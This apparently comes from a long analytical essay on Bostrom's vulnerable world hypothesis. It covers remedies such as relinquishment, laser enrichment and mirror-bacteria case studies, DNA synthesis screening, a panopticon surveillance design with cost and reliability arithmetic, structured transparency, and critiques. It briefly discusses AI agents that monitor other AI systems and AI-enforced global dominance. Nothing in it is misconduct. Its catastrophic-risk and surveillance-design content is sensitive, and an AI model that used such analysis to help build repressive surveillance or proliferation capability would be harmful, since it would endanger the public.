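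This is a good answer to the claim that restraint is pointless, but it doesn't remove the temptation to do the work. A scientist who brings a discovery forward by only a day may still earn a patent or a prize, so he can gain from work that is a waste for society. The reply also doesn't answer a developer who fears, as many Manhattan Project physicists did, that somebody *worse* will do it.

Bostrom conceded that differential development does not solve vulnerabilities that last a long time. Protection may be much harder to develop than the weapon, or destruction may remain easier than protection even at technological maturity. Delay would still help in these cases, mainly by giving time to set up policing and governance.

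### Changing what people want

The second route would change people's motives rather than the technology. Bostrom thought this unpromising for Type-1 vulnerabilities. Some Type-1 technologies would need only one willing user to cause devastation, so the apocalyptic residual would have to shrink to nothing. Others might need a few hundred, which is still a tiny fraction of humanity.

Bostrom estimated that halving the residual would reduce Type-1 risk by only about 5 or 10 per cent. He did not show the calculation, but the estimate follows from his assumption about uncertainty. Let *R* be the number of people in the residual and *K* the number of attackers it would take to devastate civilization. Nobody knows *K* in advance, because the destructiveness of the next black ball is unknown. Bostrom suggested treating *K* as roughly uniform on a logarithmic scale, so that it is as likely to fall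 between 10 and 100 as between 100 and 1,000.

If the possible values of *K* run from 10ᵃ to 10ᵇ, and *R* lies within that range, the chance that the residual is large enough is (log₁₀ *R* − *a*) ÷ (*b* − *a*). Halving *R* subtracts log₁₀ 2, or 0.30, from log₁₀ *R*, so the chance of devastation falls by 0.30 ÷ (*b* − *a*). That is 10 percentage points if the range covers three orders of magnitude and 5 if it covers six. The table assumes that everyone in the residual attacks and succeeds. Its first row uses the earlier figure of one person in a million.

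| People in the residual | Devastation, if it takes between 10 and 10,000 attackers | Devastation, if it takes between 1 and 1,000,000 attackers |
|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 97% | 65% |
| 4,000 | 87% | 60% |
| 800 | 63% | 48% |
| 80 | 30% | 32% |
| 8 | 0% | 15% |

In the last column, converting 999 of every 1,000 potential attackers still leaves a 15 per cent chance of devastation. By the same arithmetic, doubling the residual adds only 5 or 10 percentage points to the risk, which makes Ćirković's worry that oppression would enlarge it less alarming.

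The estimate has two weaknesses. It is about right when the initial risk is high, but if the risk starts at 30 per cent, a fall of 10 points removes a third of it. It also measures only whether the damage reaches the threshold for devastation. With "easy nukes", half as many attackers would destroy roughly half as many cities. This could save hundreds of millions of lives even if civilization were devastated either way, so a programme that halved the residual would be worth much more than estimated.

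Bostrom made an exception for the first few years of a technology, when perhaps only specialists in a certain kind of laboratory can use it. Screening applicants for those jobs could then reduce the risk considerably. In the earlier table of attacks, 0.4 expected successes gave a 33 per cent chance of at least one. If screening halved the expected number, the chance would fall to 18 per cent. Since the anthrax letters of 2001, American institutions that handle dangerous pathogens have had to assess whether employees are suitable. Bostrom pointed out that an attacker can look for a country with laxer rules, and that the rules mainly cover samples of microbes, while information and techniques are becoming the greater concern.

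Motives matter more in a Type-2a vulnerability. Perhaps only two states, or a handful, could strike, so it would help greatly if even a few became more peaceful. The "safe first strike" scenario would be much less frightening if the rivals felt about each other as Finland and Sweden do. Bostrom thought such a change would be difficult to achieve, but easier than converting nearly everyone in the apocalyptic residual.

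For Type-2b vulnerabilities, Bostrom imagined an action that saves anyone who takes it a fraction of their annual income, but devastates civilization if half the world's population takes it. He thought it plausible that half of humanity would take it to save less than 1 per cent of their income, or less than $200 a year for someone who earns $20,000. He based this on how little most people give to global charity, though he allowed that they might sacrifice more to avoid causing harm than to do good.

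Suppose the tipping point is a gain of 1 per cent of income and a moral awakening doubles it to 2 per cent. The awakening then prevents disaster only if the gain is between those two figures. That happens in a tenth of cases if the gain is distributed uniformly on a logarithmic scale from 0.1 to 100 per cent. But Bostrom added that a modest increase in benevolence could help indirectly, by making people readier to support rules that bind everyone. This may be the better reason to attempt it, since people often accept a tax even when they would never donate the same money voluntarily.

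### Secrecy, materials, deterrence and caution

Bostrom also considered several narrower measures, including censorship, which he called a stopgap at best because other researchers can rediscover what a censor hides. States have elaborate systems of secrecy, but these mostly protect military and intelligence secrets and rarely control scientific discoveries. American law on nuclear weapons is an exception, since it treats information about their design as classified from the moment it exists. Scientists have occasionally tried to censor themselves, but when they debated whether to publish certain research on bird flu, the controversy may have drawn more attention to the results than publication would have. Bostrom acknowledged that this record is biased, because a completely successful attempt to suppress a discovery might never become public.

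Restricting materials fails when they are as common as in "easy nukes", and deterrence fails against the apocalyptic residual.

Caution helps most with a Type-0 vulnerability, but even then one careful laboratory achieves little if careless ones soon obtain the same technology. Risk assessment reduces danger only when it leads someone to act differently, and Bostrom noted that it can create information hazards. He thought that only surveillance pointed towards a more general solution.

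### Laser enrichment after the warnings

Bostrom most wanted people to leave laser uranium enrichment alone, and events since 2019 provide a test case. The leading method, SILEX ("separation of isotopes by laser excitation"), uses a laser to excite molecules containing uranium-235 slightly more than those containing the heavier uranium-238. Equipment downstream uses this difference to separate them. Snyder (2016), in *A Proliferation Assessment of Third Generation Laser Uranium Enrichment Technology*, noted that long efforts to make laser enrichment commercially viable had had limited success.

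In November 2010 the American Physical Society petitioned the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to consider explicitly the risk that the new enrichment process would help nuclear weapons spread, according to Physics Today's *APS questions new uranium enrichment technology* (2012). In *A Watershed Moment for Proliferation*, Loehrke and Cochran (2012) quoted R. Scott Kemp, whose article Bostrom later cited, as warning that information about SILEX would leak and that more states would become interested. Kemp also said there was plenty of time to study whether the benefits justified the risk.

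The commission issued a licence that September anyway. The company, Global Laser Enrichment, never built the plant. It gave up the licence in January 2021 as part of a change of ownership, according to the NRC's *Global Laser Enrichment (GLE)*. *SILEX*, an analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, attributes the stall to low uranium prices. The world went without commercial laser enrichment for more than a decade after the first licence, but the reason was apparently poor business prospects.

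Demand then recovered. The company completed a large-scale demonstration in 2025 and applied for a new licence for a site in Paducah, Kentucky. The commission granted it after a 16-month review, twice as fast as its past reviews of such plants, according to World Nuclear News' *NRC issues licence for world's first commercial laser enrichment plant* (2026). The licence allows up to six million separative work units a year, a measure of the effort that enrichment takes. Total American output is now about 4.8 million, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *The Double-Edged Sword of Laser Enrichment*. The company has begun preparing the site and hopes to commercialize the technology by 2030, but it has not yet made a final investment decision.

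The plant would make reactor fuel with at most 8 per cent uranium-235, so the worry is that others will copy the method. NTI cites a 2016 estimate that a laser plant smaller than a basketball court could produce about 30 kilograms of 90 per cent enriched uranium a year, enough for at least one weapon. Such a plant would use less electricity than a centrifuge plant. Its parts would also be harder to track, because lasers and precision optics have many civilian uses, while governments tightly control the special steel and carbon-fibre rotors that centrifuges need.

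These developments erode barriers, as Bostrom feared, but they do not bring the world close to "easy nukes". CSIS judges that the equipment is well beyond the reach of terrorist groups and worries instead about technologically capable states. A secret plant would still need specialized expertise and uranium hexafluoride, a compound that international inspectors already monitor. The more likely result is a few more nuclear-armed states, which would make a Type-2a disaster more probable but barely change what lone attackers can do.

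No government with power over the technology tried to relinquish it, so relinquishment did not fail here. The US Department of Energy has instead helped to fund the company, and its fuel contractors include two laser enrichers, according to the American Nuclear Society's *DOE’s six LEU contracts add two laser enrichers to the HALEU lineup*. Bostrom weighed the danger against slightly cheaper nuclear energy, whereas supporters now cite less dependence on foreign suppliers and the recovery of fuel from old waste. These benefits may not outweigh the risk, but they are much more persuasive to a government than a slightly lower price.

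The case gives some support to Bostrom's 2002 view that commercial value makes a technology hard to stop, but it supports Nielsen's reply just as well, since poor economics delayed laser enrichment for years without a ban. That delay could have been used for the study Kemp requested at the time. After the 2025 demonstration, CSIS was still calling for a comprehensive public assessment of the risks and complained that much of the debate relied on outdated analyses. It recommends stricter export controls and better inspections but rejects a halt.

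### The campaign against mirror bacteria

Mirror bacteria are a better candidate for limited relinquishment. Many of the molecules of life could exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands, but living things use mostly one form of each. A mirror bacterium would be built entirely from the opposite forms. The Express Tribune's *'Mirror bacteria' synthesis could pose threat to humanity, experts warn* (2024) reported that an international group of 38 experts, including Nobel laureates, called in December 2024 for a halt to work aimed at creating one. The experts feared that such bacteria could evade the immune defences of people, animals and plants, cause lethal infections and spread uncontrollably.

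One critic, Dr Perrin, said that the warning lacked a deeper discussion of how the immune system might respond and of the many existing drugs that could reduce the danger (American Association of Immunologists [AAI], 2025). This criticism supports studying the threat further, but it hardly justifies building the organism first.

Many scientists have since taken up the cause. Participants at a 2025 conference marking the anniversary of Asilomar signed a statement that nobody should create mirror life unless research convincingly shows it would not pose severe risks. UNESCO's bioethics committee went further and recommended a precautionary global moratorium. But The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* reports that UKRI, Britain's main public research funder, only added the subject to its guidance on research that people might misuse. Paul-Enguerrand Fady, a biosecurity expert, told the magazine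 he was disappointed that no immediate moratorium had followed.

Almost all the measures against mirror bacteria so far are voluntary. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) proposed an international code of conduct and commitments by scientists and funders as a step towards government policy. Some of the scientists behind the original warning argued in Think Global Health that self-restraint is not enough. They found it hard to imagine how anyone could stop a sufficiently motivated bad actor if mirror bacteria became feasible. In Bostrom's terms, scientists noticed the danger in time to avoid a Type-0 accident, but it could return as a Type-1 vulnerability.

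The campaign against mirror bacteria has advantages that opponents of laser enrichment lacked. Hardly anyone has a use for the living organism, and some of the people best able to create it are calling for restraint. Ireland (2026), in *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*, reports that John Glass, a synthetic biologist, said pretty much everyone agrees that it is "a very, very bad idea". Researchers do want individual mirror molecules, which may lead to better medicines, but they can get those without creating a bacterium.

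Deciding where to stop is difficult. WHO's *Q&A on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) says that scientists have begun early work towards mirror bacteria, and that mirror genomes or mirror proteomes (complete sets of proteins) could be key precursors. In Bostrom's urn metaphor, these precursors are the strings between the balls. A ban on the finished organism alone would allow researchers to complete nearly every step before it, while a ban on all mirror biology would mean giving up the medicines. Drawing the line at the precursors seems most sensible because it leaves a margin of safety and still permits work on single molecules.

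It is too early to call the campaign a success. Ireland reports that no group is known to be building a mirror organism and that one may be ten to thirty years away, so the absence of mirror bacteria in 2026 would be just as likely without the campaign. A change in funding would be a better sign, since the European Union, the United States and China have all paid for related projects. The real test will come when many laboratories are able to make the organism, because a single laboratory that disagrees with the campaign could then create it.

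Scientists have time to prepare. Nield (2026), in *Scientists Fear 'Mirror Life' Could End Humanity*, reported in November on a possible way to detect mirror life. Detection would not cure an infection, but it could reveal a leak or a secret project. It would also be a rare example of a protection developed before the danger exists.

### DNA synthesis as a service

Bostrom wanted people to keep DNA synthesis but give up one form of access to it. Synthesis machines assemble DNA with a chosen sequence, which is useful for making vaccines but could also help someone make a virus. He suggested that a few closely monitored providers could supply DNA to order, instead of anybody being able to buy a machine. He also recommended that suppliers check who their customers are, laboratories run background checks on staff, and amateurs be required to have a licence.

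This kind of relinquishment is more practical than abandoning a field. Researchers would still get their DNA and lose little beyond convenience and some privacy, so they would have less reason to evade the rule. A few providers are also easier to watch than thousands of laboratories. The arrangement works only if the providers can recognize a dangerous order, including one that a customer has split into harmless-looking pieces and placed with several companies.

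Many large DNA suppliers have voluntarily screened orders since 2009 through an industry group, the International Gene Synthesis Consortium. This shows that companies will accept some restraint, but an attacker can choose a supplier that doesn't screen. If 95 of 100 suppliers screen every order perfectly, they stop 95 per cent of attackers who pick a supplier at random, but none of those who know which five don't screen. Voluntary screening therefore works best against careless or ignorant attackers, and rules have to cover every supplier to stop determined ones.

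Bostrom recommended starting with such measures because they are achievable, but warned that they protect against only some scenarios and perhaps only for a time. It is already late to restrict synthesis machines, because companies sell models that fit on a laboratory bench. Regulators could once have kept researchers from buying these machines, but must now persuade owners to return them or accept monitoring.

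## Preventive policing and global governance as the general remedy

Since restricting technology and changing people's motives would each leave much of the danger in place, Bostrom turned to what he called two governance gaps, the limited policing inside states and the limited cooperation between them. Extremely effective preventive policing would close the gap inside states, and strong global governance would close the gap between them. He argued that a general ability to survive black balls requires both, though their importance varies with the type of vulnerability:

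| Vulnerability | Preventive policing | Global governance |
|---|---|---|
| Type-1 ("easy nukes") | Essential, because nothing deters some attackers | Needed if any state refuses to police its citizens |
| Type-2a ("safe first strike") | Little help, and possibly harmful | Essential |
| Type-2b ("worse global warming") | Usually unnecessary | Needed to make every state do its part |
| Type-0 ("surprising strangelets") | Little help | Helps only if it enforces more caution |

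Surveillance adds little protection against "worse global warming" because greenhouse gases take time to build up. A government can penalize polluters afterwards, and the few who escape punishment do no great harm. But in the "runaway mob" scenario, a new technology might help criminal groups grow so fast that only unprecedented surveillance could contain them.

The last row of the table is an inference, because Bostrom hardly discusses Type-0 at this point. He claimed only that the two remedies together would be enough for most vulnerabilities. By his definition, well-coordinated actors would still cause a Type-0 disaster inadvertently, so better coordination can't prevent one unless it also makes them more careful.

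### The High-tech Panopticon

To stop a Type-1 attack, the police have to notice the preparations and step in before the attacker finishes. Bostrom wrote that the difficulty depends on how long the preparations take, how visible they are, and whether they look different from things people do innocently. He thought states could already deal with a considerable share of Type-1 cases if they used existing technology to the full. He illustrated a really intensive system with a vignette called "High-tech Panopticon", in which everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck. The name is deliberately Orwellian. The system works in five steps:

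1. The tag's cameras and microphones continuously upload encrypted video and audio.
2. Software classifies the wearer's activities in real time from hand movements, nearby objects and other clues.
3. If something looks suspicious, the software passes the feed to a "patriot monitoring station", where a "freedom officer" watches and listens.
4. The officer can ask the wearer for an explanation or a better view, or send an inspector, a drone or a police unit.
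5. The police may arrest a wearer who ignores repeated warnings.

People may take the tag off only where other sensors cover them, as in most buildings and vehicles. The software blurs intimate body parts and can hide faces and name tags until an investigation needs them. Other software and human supervisors watch the officers for abuse. In a note, Bostrom suggested letting citizens do some of the monitoring. The system would send an anonymous clip to 100 random people and pass it to the authorities only if at least ten of them thought it deserved investigation. This would be a burden if false alarms were common. At one alert per person per year, the average citizen would have to judge 100 clips a year.

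Bostrom estimated that the whole world could be kept under continuous surveillance for less than 1 per cent of world GDP if the cost fell to around $140 per person per year. For the roughly 7.6 billion people alive when he wrote, that comes to about $1.06 trillion a year. This was 1.2 per cent of world GDP at market exchange rates (roughly $86 trillion), or 0.8 per cent after adjusting for lower prices in poor countries (roughly $130 trillion). His claim therefore holds only on the adjusted figure, but market rates are the better measure for cameras and computers, which cost much the same everywhere. At market rates, the cost would have had to fall to about $113 per person. The world economy has since grown to roughly $120 trillion, so $140 for each of today's 8.2 billion people comes to just under 1 per cent even at market rates.

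The tags would take a much larger share of income in poor countries than the average. In a country with an annual income of $1,000 per person, they would cost 14 per cent of national income, so richer countries would have to pay for them. The cost also depends heavily on how often the software raises false alarms. Suppose an officer costs $20,000 a year, works 1,600 hours and spends ten minutes on each alert. If the software flags each person once a year, the officers cost about $2 per person. If it flags each person once a week, the world needs 43 million officers, at a cost of $108 per person, which is most of the $140.

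Bostrom thought the system would plausibly pay for itself at $140, even if it prevented no catastrophe, because it could nearly eliminate many crimes and so reduce spending on police, courts and prisons. He may be right about ordinary crime, but he did not estimate the cost of abuse of the system, which could easily be the largest cost.

The system would also have to be far more reliable than any police force in history. Suppose, as before, that one person in a million belongs to the apocalyptic residual, that all 8,000 of them have the weapon, and that each tries to use it once.

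| Share of attacks stopped | Attacks that succeed | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 80 | Almost 100% |
| 99.9% | 8 | Almost 100% |
| 99.99% | 0.8 | 55% |
| 99.999% | 0.08 | 8% |

Stopping 99 per cent of attacks with "easy nukes" would probably save civilization, though 80 cities would suffer a nuclear explosion. The same success rate would achieve almost nothing against a pathogen that kills billions after a single release. Bostrom and van der Merwe accepted this in the 2021 essay, writing that even one person evading the network is unacceptable if the technology is destructive and easy enough.

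Bostrom also mentioned measures that governments might take without universal monitoring, such as locking up anyone who, according to some unreliable set of indicators, has more than a 1 per cent chance of attempting to destroy a city. He expected strong public support for imprisoning a hundred innocent people for every real plotter after a few great cities had been destroyed. If one person in a million is a plotter, catching all 8,000 at that rate would mean imprisoning 800,000 innocent people. The policy would probably still miss most plotters, because an indicator would have to be about 10,000 times as common among plotters as among everyone else to justify even a 1 per cent suspicion. Milder versions would keep suspects away from the necessary equipment, or make only people on a long list of "heightened concern" wear the tags.

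### When surveillance is not enough

A state that controls everything within its borders can still attack its neighbours. Bostrom pointed out that the bloodiest wars between states depended on how well modern governments could tax, conscript and spread propaganda. He thought better domestic surveillance might indirectly help with Type-2a vulnerabilities, for example by making arms treaties easier to verify. But unless the world also had a reliable way to settle international disputes, he found it equally plausible that surveillance would make these vulnerabilities worse overall. A government that doesn't have to fear protests or mutiny at home has one less reason to avoid war.

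Bostrom wrote that effective global governance makes the solution to "safe first strike" trivial, because the governing institution simply forbids every state to use the technology destructively. It could order all nuclear weapons dismantled and inspect as intrusively as necessary, or keep an arsenal of its own in case a state broke out of the agreement. But in the 2021 essay, Bostrom and van der Merwe imagined a worse version of the scenario, with weapons so easy to hide that nobody could design a trustworthy scheme for verifying disarmament. A prohibition would then be of little use unless inspectors could watch people as well as missile silos.

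Some vulnerabilities require both remedies. Bostrom argued that if a single release of an engineered virus could kill billions, it would be unacceptable for even one state to go without continuous surveillance or something equally reliable. He compared a state that refused on constitutional privacy grounds, even if it was otherwise well governed, to a failed state that shelters pirates and terrorists. The arithmetic supports him if one accepts the scenario, because a country with 1 per cent of the world's population would contain about 80 members of the apocalyptic residual, and perfect policing everywhere else would not stop them.

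Someone would have to compel that country. Bostrom wrote that, as far as the vulnerable world hypothesis is concerned, a superpower dominant enough to impose a stabilization scheme on everyone else in a sufficiently dire emergency would in theory be satisfactory. The hypothesis also gives no reason to insist that the institution use only fully legitimate means, though he allowed that legitimacy may be attractive for other reasons. Bostrom and van der Merwe later defined effective global governance as a singleton, and took no position on whether a world government, a hegemon or close cooperation would be best.

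A hegemon could act faster than a committee of states, but trying to become one is dangerous because rivals who see a country approaching that position have a reason to strike while they still can. This is a Type-2a vulnerability. Writers on AI now treat dominance as a practical possibility. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes two routes to global government. One country or coalition could become much more powerful than the rest of the world combined, or the major powers could agree to stronger institutions to manage explosive progress and avoid a race. Either way, the resulting constitution could last for an extremely long time, because there would be no competing states and AI could enforce it. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* cites Bostrom's paper under the question of how little a victorious national project could interfere in other countries, for example through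 AI-enabled surveillance, and still keep the world stable. It adds that such a project could leave the question to later superintelligent systems.

### Why the capacity would have to exist beforehand

Bostrom doubted that it would work to wait until a black ball came into view before strengthening policing and global governance, and he used the Cold War as evidence. Everyone accepted that nuclear war might happen at any time, by accident or in a crisis. Getting rid of all or most nuclear weapons would have greatly reduced the risk and could have saved much of the more than $10 trillion (in 2018 dollars) that governments spent on them. Yet decades of effort produced only limited disarmament. A more frightening technology might create more political will, but it might also give states stronger reasons to cheat.

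International agreement is slow even when the danger is clear. Governments have to explain why they need an arrangement, answer objections, negotiate the details and build the institutions. Some hold out for better terms, and by the time one reluctant country is ready to join, another may have changed its mind. Some evidence counts against Bostrom's view, and he acknowledged in a note that the world successfully dealt with ozone depletion. But that problem developed over decades, and manufacturers found substitutes for the chemicals that caused it.

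The warning before a Type-1 disaster could be much shorter. Bostrom imagined a leading biology laboratory publishing a paper and, the following week, a blogger posting a clever way for anyone to use the result for mass destruction. In the worst case, governments would have hours or days to respond. A system like the panopticon would take many years to build, in addition to the time needed to win political support. He concluded that the system must already be in place for people to avoid devastation in such a case.

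Bostrom suggested that the capacity for preventive policing might be built in advance and left mostly unused. But for the police to switch the system on within hours, everyone would already need a tag, and the network, officers and legal powers would have to exist. Engineers would also have to teach the software to recognize preparations that nobody had thought of the week before. If the first public sign of the technology is an attack that kills billions, a standby system would be too late, and only one that runs all the time would help.

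Bostrom conceded that a standby system makes oppression more likely. He quoted Julian Sanchez's warning about compulsory home cameras that officials could activate only with a warrant. Officials might respect the law for many years, but the system would be hard to dismantle and too powerful in the hands of someone who wanted to misuse it. Bostrom called this "turnkey totalitarianism" and accepted that building it is a risk even if nobody intends to use it for oppression.

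Bostrom replied that a careful project begun in calm times might *reduce* the risk of totalitarianism by preventing a more dangerous project begun in a crisis. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance of a crisis in which governments rush to build a surveillance system, and a 50 per cent chance that such a system produces a tyranny. Waiting then carries a 10 per cent risk of tyranny, and building early is safer in this respect if the careful system carries less. If the chance of a crisis is only 2 per cent, building early is safer only if the careful system's risk is below 1 per cent. The reply therefore works only for someone who already thinks that such a crisis is fairly likely. Bostrom also replied that even a net increase in the risk of totalitarianism might be worth accepting for protection against Type-1 threats.

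### What Bostrom concluded

Bostrom concluded that his analysis provides a *pro tanto* reason (one that other reasons may outweigh) for strengthening surveillance, preventive policing and global governance. He explicitly offered no judgement about the overall balance. Bostrom and van der Merwe repeated this in 2021, adding that none of it seems very appealing. They left out the $140 estimate and said only that the system might soon become technically feasible.

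He also limited the conclusion to particular powers. States would need to be able to suppress, with extreme reliability, activities that a very large majority strongly disapproves of. Global institutions would need to be able to prevent wars between great powers, arms races in weapons of mass destruction and the worst environmental disasters, but would not need to make states cooperate on much else. These limits would be hard to enforce, since cameras used to detect bomb-making could also be used to monitor political activity, such as printing leaflets.

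Bostrom considered the strength of his reason for surveillance and global governance roughly proportional to the probability that the vulnerable world hypothesis is true. It must also depend on whether these measures would work. Suppose the hypothesis has a 20 per cent chance of being true, and the measures would prevent the devastation in half of those cases. They would then lower the risk by 10 percentage points, but a 10 per cent chance of their causing an equally bad tyranny would cancel that benefit.

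Readers have often taken the panopticon as a proposal, and whether it was one became the main dispute in the comments on the critical essay that recommended drawing balls faster. Several commenters objected that the author had treated an analysis as a plan. The author pointed to the paper's opening summary, where Bostrom wrote that a general capacity to deal with Type-1 inventions "would need a system of ubiquitous real-time worldwide surveillance". The commenters are right that this describes what a certain kind of protection requires and doesn't recommend it. But it is a strong statement to put at the front of a policy paper without its later qualifications, and one of Bostrom's defenders conceded that Bostrom probably should have been clearer.

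### Structured transparency

Bostrom suggested "structured transparency" to make a surveillance system harder to abuse. Several independent bodies would have to give permission before the system could operate, and each official would see only the information they legitimately needed. He thought there might be no fundamental barrier to a system that is very effective at its official job and still somewhat resistant to misuse, but he left open how likely anyone is to achieve this.

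*Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* (Trask, Bluemke and colleagues, 2020) explained the idea in more detail. Drexler, whose nanotechnology had worried Joy and Bostrom twenty years earlier, proposed the name. A simple example is a dog trained to smell explosives, which can show that a bag is safe without revealing its contents. By contrast, a surveillance camera used to show whether a suspect was in a certain place also records everyone else there and what they were doing. Whoever receives the recording can copy it and use it for something else. Appointing a supervisor creates another problem, because the supervisor then has the information too and also has to be watched.

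Trask and colleagues divide the task into five parts, and it is easy to see what each would mean for the freedom tags:

- **Input privacy:** Computers analyse the footage while it is still encrypted, so nobody sees it.
- **Output privacy:** An officer who receives an alert can't work backwards from it to learn other things about the wearer.
- **Input verification:** A digital signature proves that the footage comes from a real tag and is not a forgery.
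- **Output verification:** An auditor can check that the software ran only the approved tests, without looking at the footage.
- **Flow governance:** Nobody can change the rules unless several parties agree, and cryptography enforces this.

These tools would improve on the supervisors in Bostrom's vignette, but Trask and colleagues note that one leading way of computing on encrypted data requires heavy computation even for fairly simple tasks. Using it on continuous video of eight billion people would cost far more than ordinary analysis, so the safest version of the panopticon would be more expensive than the $140 version.

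Requiring more permissions also makes abuse less likely but wrongful refusal more likely. Suppose five bodies each have an independent 10 per cent chance of falling under a tyrant's control. If all five must agree, the tyrant gets the system only once in 100,000 cases. But if each also has an independent 10 per cent chance of wrongly refusing in an emergency, at least one will refuse 41 per cent of the time. If any three of the five are enough, each kind of failure has about a 0.9 per cent chance. The assumption of independence is the weak point, because someone who seizes a government usually seizes its courts, ministries and police together.

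A regime that controls the police could also ignore the cryptography and order everyone to wear a new tag. Trask and colleagues call their tools "morally agnostic" because a system can enforce a harmful flow of information as precisely as a good one. In a note, Bostrom repeated his 2011 warning that governments elsewhere might copy such a system, and added that they might leave out its safeguards.

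### Whether a surveillance state would be safer

The critic who wanted people to draw balls faster also argues that a global surveillance state would probably increase existential risk, so we should reject it even if existential risk is all that matters. Such a state can prevent disasters only while it holds power, so it has a reason to crush dissent, blame scapegoats for its failures, and hold back any invention that might create rivals to its rulers. Enforced stagnation would be an existential disaster by Bostrom's definition. Its rulers would also want the most dangerous technologies for themselves, starting with the nuclear arsenal and the AI monitoring that Bostrom described. A world without borders could still have civil wars, which have been among the deadliest wars in history.

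The historical part of this argument is strong. The Khmer Rouge killed roughly a fifth of Cambodia's population, or more, in less than four years without surveillance cameras. A world government that treated everyone as they treated Cambodians would pass Bostrom's threshold of 15 per cent. No state has ever come near killing that share of the world's population, but none has governed all of it. There is less historical evidence about how often a competent and initially democratic government turns into such a regime, and the answer to the objection depends mostly on that.

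The critic adds that having the power to solve a problem doesn't make a government want to solve it. Economists have long known that farm subsidies are wasteful, yet nearly every country has them, because they benefit a small and politically active group. A world government could spread the cost of such favours over billions of people. A commenter replied that Bostrom had called the solution trivial without promising that anyone would adopt it, and that the word "effective" may imply a government that aims at the right things. This reply defends Bostrom's wording but doesn't answer the critic's objection, because Bostrom did not explain how to make a global institution effective in that sense.

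Another reply was that the world might need unusually strong surveillance only for a dangerous period, and only for certain activities. The critic answered that this is reasonable only if people have a reliable way to take the surveillance powers back. The reply also applies poorly to the vulnerabilities that worried Bostrom most, because the dangerous period never ends if a weapon stays easy to make and no defence is possible.

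One commenter suggested that a state with immensely powerful AI would have no reason to execute dissenters, since they could not threaten it. But *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) argues that rulers would also lose much of their reason to look after their citizens if AI could do the work and the fighting. States have historically needed their citizens to work, pay taxes and fight, and this dependence may have kept governments responsive even more than elections did.

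### Repression and the apocalyptic residual

Ćirković fears a vicious circle in which surveillance radicalizes people, who then give governments a reason for more surveillance. He expects this to worsen Type-1 and Type-2a vulnerabilities in particular.

Whether surveillance would defeat itself in this way depends on how well it works. If there are initially 8,000 attackers, and surveillance stops 30 per cent of attacks but enlarges the residual by half, 8,400 attacks succeed, more than the original 8,000. If it stops 99 per cent, only 800 succeed, even if the residual grows tenfold. Ćirković's objection therefore applies most strongly to weak and resented systems, and to the years when a government is still building a strong one.

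Ćirković presents his ideas more as additions to Bostrom's policies than as criticisms of them. He recommends mapping technologies in advance and deradicalizing people who might misuse them. He expects deradicalization to be easier with people who turned against humanity because they opposed tyranny, since their opposition suggests a sound moral core. He also mentions settling space, where engineers could test risky technologies far from civilization, but accepts that this is a distant prospect. In a footnote he defends Bostrom against the charge of simply promoting totalitarianism, arguing that the measures in the paper are proportionate to the threat. He writes that something like the panopticon could prove necessary if humanity is unlucky enough.

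### Benefits counted and costs set aside

Bostrom wrote that he would say almost nothing about the possible downsides of his two remedies, partly because they are already well known. He warned readers not to infer that the arguments against the remedies are weak. Near the end he did list several downsides: despots could protect themselves from rebellion, an intolerant majority could impose its views on every part of life, and people might become bland and guarded if everything they said was on the record. He also repeated his warning that a bad world government might be permanent. He then listed benefits, including less crime, more trust, fewer wars and perhaps more help for the poor.

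Bostrom's discussion of surveillance is lopsided, although it is legitimate to examine one consideration at a time and he was candid about doing so. He gives a price for the cameras, a description of the tags and several vivid disasters that they might prevent, but covers the drawbacks in a page of general remarks with no probabilities. Readers who remember only the examples will therefore come away with an argument for surveillance.

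Bostrom defined devastation by deaths and lost economic output. A permanent global tyranny that kept its subjects alive and productive would not meet that definition, although it is one of the worst outcomes in his own classification of existential risks. The measure he used to show why the world might need preventive policing and global governance therefore barely captures their main danger. Surveillance technology can also be a black ball under the stricter, existential version of the hypothesis. He counted institutional designs and methods of organizing people as technologies, so the urn contains cheap methods of permanent political control as well as engineered viruses.

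### Surveillance since 2019

Bostrom thought the world might drift towards total surveillance without any great shock, because each step would be convenient or profitable, until "one more turn of the screw" was enough to complete the system. Recent reporting fits this better than it fits his idea of a crash programme. *The Law Can't Keep Up with Flock's AI Surveillance* (Bondank, 2026) describes how the American company Flock promised to read licence plates but built a system that can track dissenters. *We're sleepwalking into an AI surveillance dystopia* (Ball, 2026) argues that technology for observing people on an industrial scale is already in widespread use. Federal agencies can legally buy bulk data. Someone who once linked a social media account to a shop for a discount may have revealed who is behind an anonymous profile.

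In *AI and the Commercial Data Loophole*, Patel (2026) warns that the Pentagon's access to commercial language models gives it a powerful surveillance tool that it could use against Americans. Privacy International's *Artificial Intelligence Agencies* reports that intelligence services appear to use AI, almost entirely in secret, to make sense of vast amounts of public and private data, and that Britain exempts its agencies from many of the relevant rules. If outsiders don't know what a system does, they can't check whether it has the kind of safeguards that Trask and colleagues describe.

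AI also weakens the limit that expense once put on surveillance, when a secret police force needed a person to listen to each conversation. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) finds that AI dramatically reduces the money and labour required, and that predictive policing lets a regime act against opponents before they do anything. A state can use much the same equipment to stop terrorists before they attack and to repress dissidents before they act. The paper also notes that many American police departments have used predictive systems and that surveillance technology is sold internationally, so the danger is not confined to dictatorships.

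None of these systems comes close to the reliability needed to stop a Type-1 attack. A tyrant could break most opposition movements with a system that finds 90 per cent of dissidents, but the same detection rate would not prevent the release of a doomsday virus. A country that stopped halfway through building such a system would therefore have most of the political dangers of surveillance and little of the protection that Bostrom hoped for.

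### Narrower kinds of monitoring

Some recent proposals call for monitoring machines instead of people. *A Criminology of Machines* (2025) suggests AI "policing agents" that monitor other AI systems in real time and intervene when their behaviour exceeds a set risk threshold. This could help if an attacker needed an AI system to design the weapon, but it would do nothing about a bomb made from glass, metal and a battery. People would still be watched, because monitoring an AI system usually means monitoring what its users ask it to do. The paper acknowledges that abnormal behaviour is hard to define in such opaque systems, that policing agents could themselves be used for abuse, and that they would probably need cross-border oversight.

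*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) doubts that states can provide such oversight. It questions how anyone could enforce global limits on AI without global surveillance of every use of it, and recommends that the United States concentrate on governance at home. It expects private governance organizations to do more for international cooperation in the long run, since they work across borders more easily than governments. Such organizations might spread good safety standards among companies that want them, but they have no power over a state that refuses. Bostrom thought the world needed global governance to deal with such states.

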